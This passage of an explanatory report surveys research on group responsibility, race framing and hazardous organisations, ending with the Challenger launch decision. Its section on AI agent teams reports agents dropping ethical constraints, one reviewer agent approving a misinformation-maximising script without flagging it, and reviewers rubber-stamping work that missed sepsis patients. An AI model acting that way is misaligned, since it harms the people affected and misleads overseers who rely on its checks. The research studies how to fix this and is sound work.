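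In an earlier working paper on these experiments, Falk and Szech reported that participants' beliefs about whether their choice was pivotal were a main driver of the results. The effect grew when participants went through the experiment a second time. Another of their early versions found that many more mice died in total under the group rule. Much of that increase would occur even if the rule changed nobody's behaviour, though it seems to change behaviour too. If 40 per cent of people take the money in both conditions, a mouse in the individual condition has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, while the eight mice in the group condition have less than a 2 per cent chance.

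### Handing over the decision

An executive who expects to be blamed for a decision may prefer that someone else make it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let participants choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to another person. Other participants could then punish them. Delegating the choice effectively shifted responsibility for it, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

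*Shifting the Blame* reports that a simple measure of each person's responsibility predicted punishment better than a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to repay unkindness did.

Jensen and Meckling recommend giving decision rights to the people who have the relevant knowledge. Bartling and Fischbacher's result suggests that leaders may also delegate to avoid blame, and an outsider could find the two motives hard to tell apart. If the chief executive had let the committee make the final decision in March, she might have been deferring to its expertise or arranging for it to take the blame in June. One sign would be whether she also handed over decisions that were likely to go well. Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance may reduce the temptation to shift blame, because a leader who delegates would still answer for how she set up the decision.

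These experiments put real money or animals at stake, but the participants were mostly strangers. Committee members usually know each other, so one who always lets others take the blame will get a reputation for it, and one who refuses to join in a bad decision may persuade the rest outside the meeting.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to run similar comparisons with AI agents, here meaning language models with assigned roles and tools for tasks such as sending messages or editing files. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants on problems based on real US enforcement actions. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans.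 In the other two, they wrote software.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, ethics meant following principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Another language model scored the proposals, but human raters who judged 74 of them found the same difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more of the tasks, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

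The transcripts suggest how it arose. A manager agent divided the work into pieces, and ethical constraints that it left out of a piece tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Other agents raised concerns by email, but they often got no answer and no further messages. In one software run, an agent wrote a test script with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the script without pointing out the conflict.

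Claude Sonnet 4 showed the gap, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost none on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and the other had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

### Nine agents and 28 patients

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In their main task, agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions described a missed case as fatal.

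The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment. The budget covers treatment for only 14 people. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

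In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders, which all ran on the same model and could not talk to one another. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught. The table shows how far the team's score fell below the single agent's on this task and on a second one, a news recommender.

| Claude model | Sepsis task: points lost by the team | News task: points lost by the team |
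|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A loss of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour by testing the model alone, or even by testing the team on the other task.

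### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, meaning that an agent in a team leaves undone what it would have done alone. Patients could be missed at several points. Perhaps no agent ran the finished program on real patient records. If one did, it might not have noticed the missed cases, or it might have noticed them but treated them as another agent's problem or argued that they did not matter.

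To measure this, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. For several arrangements, they then compared the safety gain over the ordinary team before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. If the behaviours explain a gain, adjusting for them should shrink it towards zero.

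| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Gain after allowing for testing, discovering and fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The figures are averages over all five models. For the single agent, controlling for testing reduced the gain from 24 points to 18, adding discovery as a control reduced it to 17, and adding fixing reduced it to 4. Discovering harm without fixing it did not help, and with testing and fixing held constant, runs in which an agent discovered harm had lower safety scores, presumably because there was more harm to discover.

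The evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but not whether agents tested or fixed things, so runs in which agents fixed things may have been better in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. The researchers required it to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded, which limits hindsight bias but may not eliminate it.

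### Why a safety lead helped and reviewers did not

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of closing the gap. They had coders review one another's work, paired each coder with a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager review everything. They repeated all three arrangements with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably brought the teams up to the single agent's level.

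Judging by the transcripts in Shen and colleagues' paper, one reason is that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without looking further. Another may be that a reviewer responds to one coder's submission, while the patients die because of how all the parts behave together. Once a review step exists, each coder can also leave safety problems for the reviewer to catch.

One instruction made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told them all to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. This did not reliably work. Appointing one of the eight coders as safety lead helped much more, though unevenly on two of the five models. The lead had the same task as the other coders and the same permission to change any file, but was the only one responsible for the whole system's safety. The comparison is close to a direct test of the advice that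 safety should be everyone's job, and it supports Diekmann's reason for giving the job to one particular person. Requiring coders to take their concerns to the manager did not reliably work either. The manager could read the files but could not edit them, so it depended on others to make any change.

The best arrangement combined the safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or discovered anything. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their separate decisions, while the lead made sure someone checked the result.

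More caution is not always better, because catching more cases in this task almost always meant spending more. Teams with both the lead and the document caught more cases on average than the single agent did. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the single agent had struck the right balance between catching cases and limiting spending. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard but don't try to prove that it had. Few hospitals would complain about the extra treatment if the alternative were missing half of the patients with sepsis, but the same arrangement could be too cautious when less is at stake.

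### A weaker result on the news task

In the second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. Most of the popular articles were false. The program was supposed to get at least 5 million views while keeping misinformation to 5 per cent of the list. A full list could not meet either goal. The 50 most popular articles had only 4.3 million views in total, and with only 45 true articles available, at least five of the 50 (10 per cent) had to be false.

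Having both a lead and a document again helped most, but a lead alone added less than 2 points. Testing, discovering and fixing explained only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and that could have been due to chance. In the ordinary teams, an agent discovered harm in about 7 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task.

Most of the gap on this task must have another cause. Shen and colleagues found that single agents working on a similar recommender usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost never did. If the safeguard is lost when the manager divides up the work, the team is less safe from the start, however carefully anyone checks the result later. The manager would then have failed to pass on the goal, as happened with the committee that received two lines instead of four pages, rather than the team having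 failed to act on a known danger.

Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consulting tasks with an independent ethics lead in place of the safety lead. On Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent. For most other models, the gap between teams and the single agent was smaller to begin with. The comparison excludes runs that produced no proposal (124 of 150 in one condition), so it provides little evidence about when an agent should refuse the work altogether.

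Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Anthropic employees took part in both studies. The nine agents in each team were copies of the same model, so they probably shared blind spots.

The results also don't show how people behave. The agents had no salaries, friendships or fear of dismissal, so a team can neglect a danger that one member working alone would have dealt with even when none of these is present. But language models learn from human writing, and they may be reproducing office habits that people have for different reasons. The remedy may not work for people either. An AI safety lead can rewrite a colleague's code without causing resentment, but a human safety lead would be overruling people she has to keep working with.

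## Experiments on abstract, national and competitive framings

When the chief executive of the invented company tells her committee that the country must win, she changes the decision in three ways. She turns a question about one filter and one release date into something vast and remote, invites five employees to think of themselves as acting for a nation, and reminds them of a rival. Each change could affect how they vote, possibly in different directions. "Humanity must choose" is just as vast, but it leaves no rival outside the group. Speeches tend to combine abstraction, group identity and competition, so it helps that experimenters have mostly studied them separately.

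### Distance and abstract thinking

One worry about grand language is that it makes people think abstractly and so neglect practical steps. The first part of this worry has a basis in construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s. According to the theory, people picture an event more abstractly the further away it seems in time, space, likelihood or social terms. They think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. In March, an outbreak that might follow the release of an AI model is distant in all four ways.

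Researchers often measure abstraction with a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of an everyday action. Locking a door, for instance, can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, people who imagined acting next year chose the abstract descriptions much more often than people who imagined acting tomorrow. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated that study and one on spatial distance, and designed similar tests for the other two kinds of psychological distance. Altogether, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory.

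| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Acting nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% or a 5% chance of moving house | No single original | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar to themselves acting | No single original | −0.27 |

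The effect of time is about a third of one answer on a 19-item questionnaire. An experimenter would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but the typical earlier study had 70. The social result was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions also sound nicer, and participants preferred nicer descriptions of people like themselves. The result disappeared when Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this.

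Defenders of the theory blame the replication's methods for its result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, cites inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and reports a new study that does find an effect of time. Inattention is probably not the main explanation, because leaving out the roughly 17 per cent of participants who could not say what they had been asked to imagine barely changed the estimates. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project presented at a conference, repeated 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. Time may have a small effect, but one as large as the original study reported is hard to believe.

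Even a large effect would only show how people describe actions, not whether they act. Research on climate change has looked at action more directly. Campaigners often try to make the danger feel closer, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, finds little evidence in earlier research that this works on its own. Replacing "humanity" with "people in this city" therefore probably won't do much to get the committee to act on the evaluator's nine failures.

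### One victim and many

Each further life may also seem to count for less as the number at risk grows, an effect Paul Slovic calls psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in saving the same number in a camp of 250,000.

Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, distinguish this response to numbers from the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more to a particular person they know something about. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let participants donate part of their pay to fight hunger. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read only about Rokia gave about twice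 as much as those who read only the statistics, and participants who read both gave less than those who read only her story.

Later studies found little or no such effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With a correlation of that size, someone who read about an identified victim would be more helpful than someone who did not about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charitable appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many.

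Identifying a victim seems to affect people's emotions more reliably than their donations. In the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and personal stories made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate, and in one study seemed to make them less willing. The effect may also vary between situations. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, while people in a good mood did not. Attaching a photograph of one patient to the evaluator's report might therefore upset the committee without changing its vote.

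Reminding people of those they cannot help may affect them more when they have a small part in a large problem. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, found that people felt less good about helping a child when they were also thinking of children they could not help. They call this pseudoinefficacy because the help is worth just as much to the child who gets it. They suggest that feeling less good also makes people less motivated to help.

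The engineer who built the filter could make the same mistake if a colleague told him that five other companies had no filter. But it is a mistake only if his filter still prevents as much harm as before. If the people it stops can use another company's model instead, he has good reason to think his work achieves less. Charity appeals rarely have this problem, because feeding one child does not make another go hungry. Telling staff about the full scale of a global danger could therefore discourage them for a bad reason or a sound one, and a drop in enthusiasm would look the same in both cases.

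### How people judge human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think of human extinction as different in kind from a very large disaster, using a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater: the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying.

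The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second involves the loss of humanity's future. Someone who picks the second finds extinction uniquely bad. The table shows what share of the people who had ranked the outcomes as expected picked the second difference in several versions of the question.

| Version of the question | UK sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
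| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived | 77% | 67% |

A few sentences doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Chance could explain the increase among Americans in the version where people can't have children, but the other increases over the plain version are statistically clear. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people in the plain version concentrate on the immediate deaths, and that more people consider what else extinction would destroy when no humans die or when somebody mentions the future.

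These results do not show that a chief executive could make her staff more careful by talking about humanity's long future. The participants were judging how bad an outcome would be, and a later experiment found that people can change such beliefs without changing their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. Some first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The comparison lowered the typical answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but it made no clear difference to how participants would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and ordinary concerns such as health care and education.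 With or without the comparison, participants leaned slightly towards preventing extinction.

People's priorities also depend on how the question is asked. In one of the American samples in the same paper, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, participants ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, below homelessness and law and order. People in a company may likewise agree with their chief executive that the survival of humanity matters most but be unwilling to delay a launch for it.

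Participants also rated how able different actors were to reduce the risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9 and a typical citizen 3.0. This ranking is reasonable, but it does not show that talk of extinction makes people leave the problem to governments, because nobody rated a smaller danger for comparison. The evaluator also differs from a typical citizen because she has seen the nine answers herself.

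### Groups against groups

Acting for a nation means acting for one group among others. Psychologists have long compared how groups and individuals play the prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice is to compete, though both would do better if they cooperated. In a typical experiment, some participants play one against one. Others play for the same payoffs in two groups of about three, and each group discusses what to do and makes a joint choice.

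Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals and found that groups competed more, by an average of nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. They attribute the difference to greater fear, because members of a group expect another group to take advantage of them, and to greater greed, because members can encourage one another to take advantage first. The difference was larger when members had to reach a joint decision and when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply. It was smaller when the opponent returned whatever treatment it had received.

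These results suggest that a release committee that believes it is racing a foreign competitor will compete harder than its members would alone, because it is making a joint decision in a sharp conflict of interest. They also suggest that a rival that reliably answers restraint with restraint could make the committee compete less. But the participants were deciding for a few people in the same room. Groups could also talk over their decisions, while individuals had no one to talk to, so the extra competition could come from discussion as much as from loyalty to the group.

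Research on nations has instead compared how people treat compatriots and foreigners. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations*, Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) had more than 18,000 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners whose nationality they sometimes knew. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, even when their choices were private, and to a similar degree in every country studied. Each participant decided alone and on their own behalf. Neither body of work includes an experiment closer to the chief executive's appeal, which would tell some people that they were choosing for their country and others that they were choosing for their firm, with the same payoffs and the same opponent.

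### The name of the game

In a 2004 paper, *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play several rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma for money, telling some that it was called the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was called the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game. People who knew the students had predicted which of them would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. The name also had a strong effect in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

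Two explanations fit these results. The word "community" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to cooperate, which makes cooperation feel safer and fairer. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in Sweden that separated the two explanations, with the game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The original effect appeared when both players chose at once, but vanished when the second player knew what the first had done. If the name had made people want to cooperate, the effect should have remained. Anna Dreber and colleagues later found no effect of such labels in three large experiments in which one person divided money with another and had no opponent's choice to predict.

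In these replications, the label has a real but narrower effect. Calling AI development a race may lead each company to expect the others to hurry, even if it doesn't make anyone more reckless by temperament. The label would do the most damage when every company hears it and none can see what the others are doing. Companies can see their rivals' releases but learn much less about how long each one was tested, so these expectations could do considerable harm. Letting outsiders verify the testing might weaken the effect of race talk more than banning the word would.

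### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an actual but very small race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move advanced the company one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 more units of money than a Safe one, whatever the other player did.

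The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it ran for nine rounds on average. The company that went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

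The incentives are easier to see from what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| How the two players behave | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (each earns) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (each earns) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe (the winner earns) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones under the 10 per cent cap, but much worse under the higher caps. Still, one Unsafe move is enough to beat a careful rival under any cap, and it carries a risk of at most 10 per cent.

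Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected fewer Unsafe choices under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but the share was 56 per cent in both. This may be because the higher cap hardly changes the reward for a single well-timed Unsafe move, as the table shows. They also expected people who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task to choose differently in the race, but found no such link. They added the 10 per cent cap after seeing the early results. Players under it chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a significantly higher share in a simple comparison, but the difference was not statistically clear in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants from the second round onward.

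The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players tended to respond to an Unsafe move by choosing Unsafe themselves. Among players whose own last move had been Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. With the kind of model the researchers had preregistered, the odds ratio was closer to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

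The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead seemed less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in a regression that controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that did not (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The two players in a pair also influence each other throughout, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations isolates the effect of one move on the next.

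They also compared four simple strategies in a mathematical model. Under the 90 per cent cap, the only equilibrium among the four was to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Careful development can therefore be stable in this race if the danger to the winner is high enough and each side can see what the other did. Real players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A setback in the game also cost only the winner, whereas a real outbreak would mostly harm people outside both companies.

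Every participant had a rival and was told they were competing for "technological supremacy". The experiment therefore cannot show that either competition or race framing makes people choose Unsafe. To test competition, researchers would need some participants to develop the technology with no rival. They could test framing by keeping the rival and the payoffs the same, but telling half of the participants that the task is a race and the rest that it is two parallel projects.

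### Changing the words about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to testing framing in a survey published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All respondents to their experiment first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an argument for keeping the United States ahead, some a warning about the dangers of an arms race, some an appeal to common humanity, and the rest nothing more. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of investing more in military AI and one in favour of working hard to cooperate with China.

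Respondents who had read the warning agreed more with the statement about cooperating than with the one about investing. But answers to the two statements were almost unrelated across the sample, so many people apparently saw no conflict between them. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of different messages about a race, not the effect of describing AI as a race. Respondents were also only giving opinions, not deciding whether to build or release anything. A comparison with people who had not read about a race would be worth making, because American politicians regularly use a race with China as an argument against regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes.

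In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) changed the description of a race, but their players were language models. They ran Fernández Domingos and Han's game on seven models and added versions with three to five companies. In some runs, the instructions described an executive who believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint; in others, the executive believed that they do better only at each other's expense. In the larger races, the link between a company's position and its Unsafe choices varied with the model and the character it had been given.

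Those differences are hard to interpret because some of the models had trouble with the game itself. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a move was worth. Changing how it had to report its choice could also alter its later moves, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same.

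## Accident investigations and field studies of hazardous organisations

Few participants in these experiments had much to lose, but the people who argued over the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 had seven lives, their careers and a large contract at stake. They later had to tell a public inquiry what each of them had known and said.

### What the engineers knew about the O-rings

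Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the launch pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to keep burning gas from escaping. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that pressure made the joints open slightly instead of closing. A Marshall engineer recommended a redesign, but the design stayed the same. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas burned part of an O-ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. But the joint had held, and engineers began to work out how much burning a ring could survive. By the end of 1982, Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, so a single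 leak could destroy the shuttle.

In January 1985 NASA launched a shuttle with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told Marshall that this was "not desirable" but "acceptable". After worse damage to a different kind of joint that April, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on an unresolved problem, and then waived it before every flight. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back as the gap beside it widened. At 100°F the ring never lost contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

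In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could cost lives. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to take the problem off its list of open items, because Marshall had asked it to close old ones. On 23 January 1986 someone at Marshall marked the problem closed, although nobody had fixed the joint. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it had kept the launch constraint out of the reviews for *Challenger*.

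### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the scheduled time. Ebeling gathered the Thiokol engineers and telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked for Lund to be involved because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the rest of the evening from testimony.

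In a first call at 5.45 pm, Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme one level above them, but Reinartz decided not to.

At 8.45 pm, 34 people in three states joined a second call. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and described the jet-black grease his team had found behind the O-rings after the cold flight a year earlier. When the others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, and he answered that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse. Lund then gave the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

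Mulloy asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president whose recommendation he formally relied on, and Kilminster also said no. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. For a short time, then, Thiokol had something close to the authority to stop the launch, because its managers only had to repeat their answer.

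Instead Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning, and at about 10.30 pm Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol stayed off the line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly held up photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At 11 pm Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

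Lund said he changed his mind because he thought the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, remarked that proof of failure was impossible, since even on *Challenger* five of the six joints in question held.

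Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it at 11.45 pm. McDonald later said he had refused to sign it. He had kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida, who told him the decision was not his concern. Around the same time, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy regarded these as a problem for his own level of management, and one that Thiokol had now resolved. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all told the Commission they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

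A second warning failed the next morning because of its wording. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch tower. The president of its space transportation division told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. The managers told Aldrich that they could not assure him it was safe, which he took as a reservation rather than an objection. The ice did no harm, but *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing everyone on board.

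### Misconduct or habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the verdict as being that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. This wording is close to Thompson's standard for ignorance.

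The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had wanted an example of an organisation breaking rules, and that NASA looked like one from the Commission's report. In the National Archives, she found that managers had followed their procedures and that commissioners had misunderstood the managers' technical language. She called the process that led to the launch the normalisation of deviance. People find a reason to accept a departure from what the design allows, see nothing terrible happen, and treat the new level of damage as the starting point next time. She said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside.

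The launch constraint illustrates the disagreement. Mulloy waived it before every flight, which looks to an outsider like ignoring a rule. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to present the latest damage at each review and show that it fell within past experience, and that he had done so. Even Boisjoly and McDonald, who fought the launch, had accepted earlier ones. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying within the range of existing data, and McDonald signed the December request to close the O-ring problem.

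But rule-following does not explain everything. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall never reported this one. Some engineers also never came to regard the damage as normal. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint, but said he had expressed this view "not to the right people". According to the Online Ethics Center, he said ten years later that he should have done more.

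Vaughan's account better explains how the joint came to seem acceptable over several years, while the Commission's better explains why Thiokol gave way in half an hour. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Replacing Mason and Mulloy might have changed the outcome on 27 January, but if Vaughan is right, their successors would have inherited the same reasons for thinking the next flight was safe. Her account does not excuse the managers by Thompson's standard, though, because a manager who has raised the limit on acceptable damage several times ought to expect that he may be wrong about the next limit.

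### Temperature and hindsight

During the teleconference, the participants compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, at temperatures ranging from 53°F to 75°F, and found no obvious pattern. The Commission found one when it included the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

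If temperature made no difference and damage struck seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance of it striking all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. Anyone at Thiokol or Marshall could have made this comparison before the launch, and it would have given Boisjoly the numbers he lacked.

The link between cold and joint damage was easier to see after the accident, when the commissioners already suspected the cold. In January 1986 temperature was one of several possible causes, and engineers had good evidence for another, the compressed air they used to test the joints before each flight. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. When Marshall raised the test pressure on one type of joint, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and after a further increase in pressure it rose to 88 per cent. A reasonable engineer could therefore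 have doubted that cold was the culprit, even though it was.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

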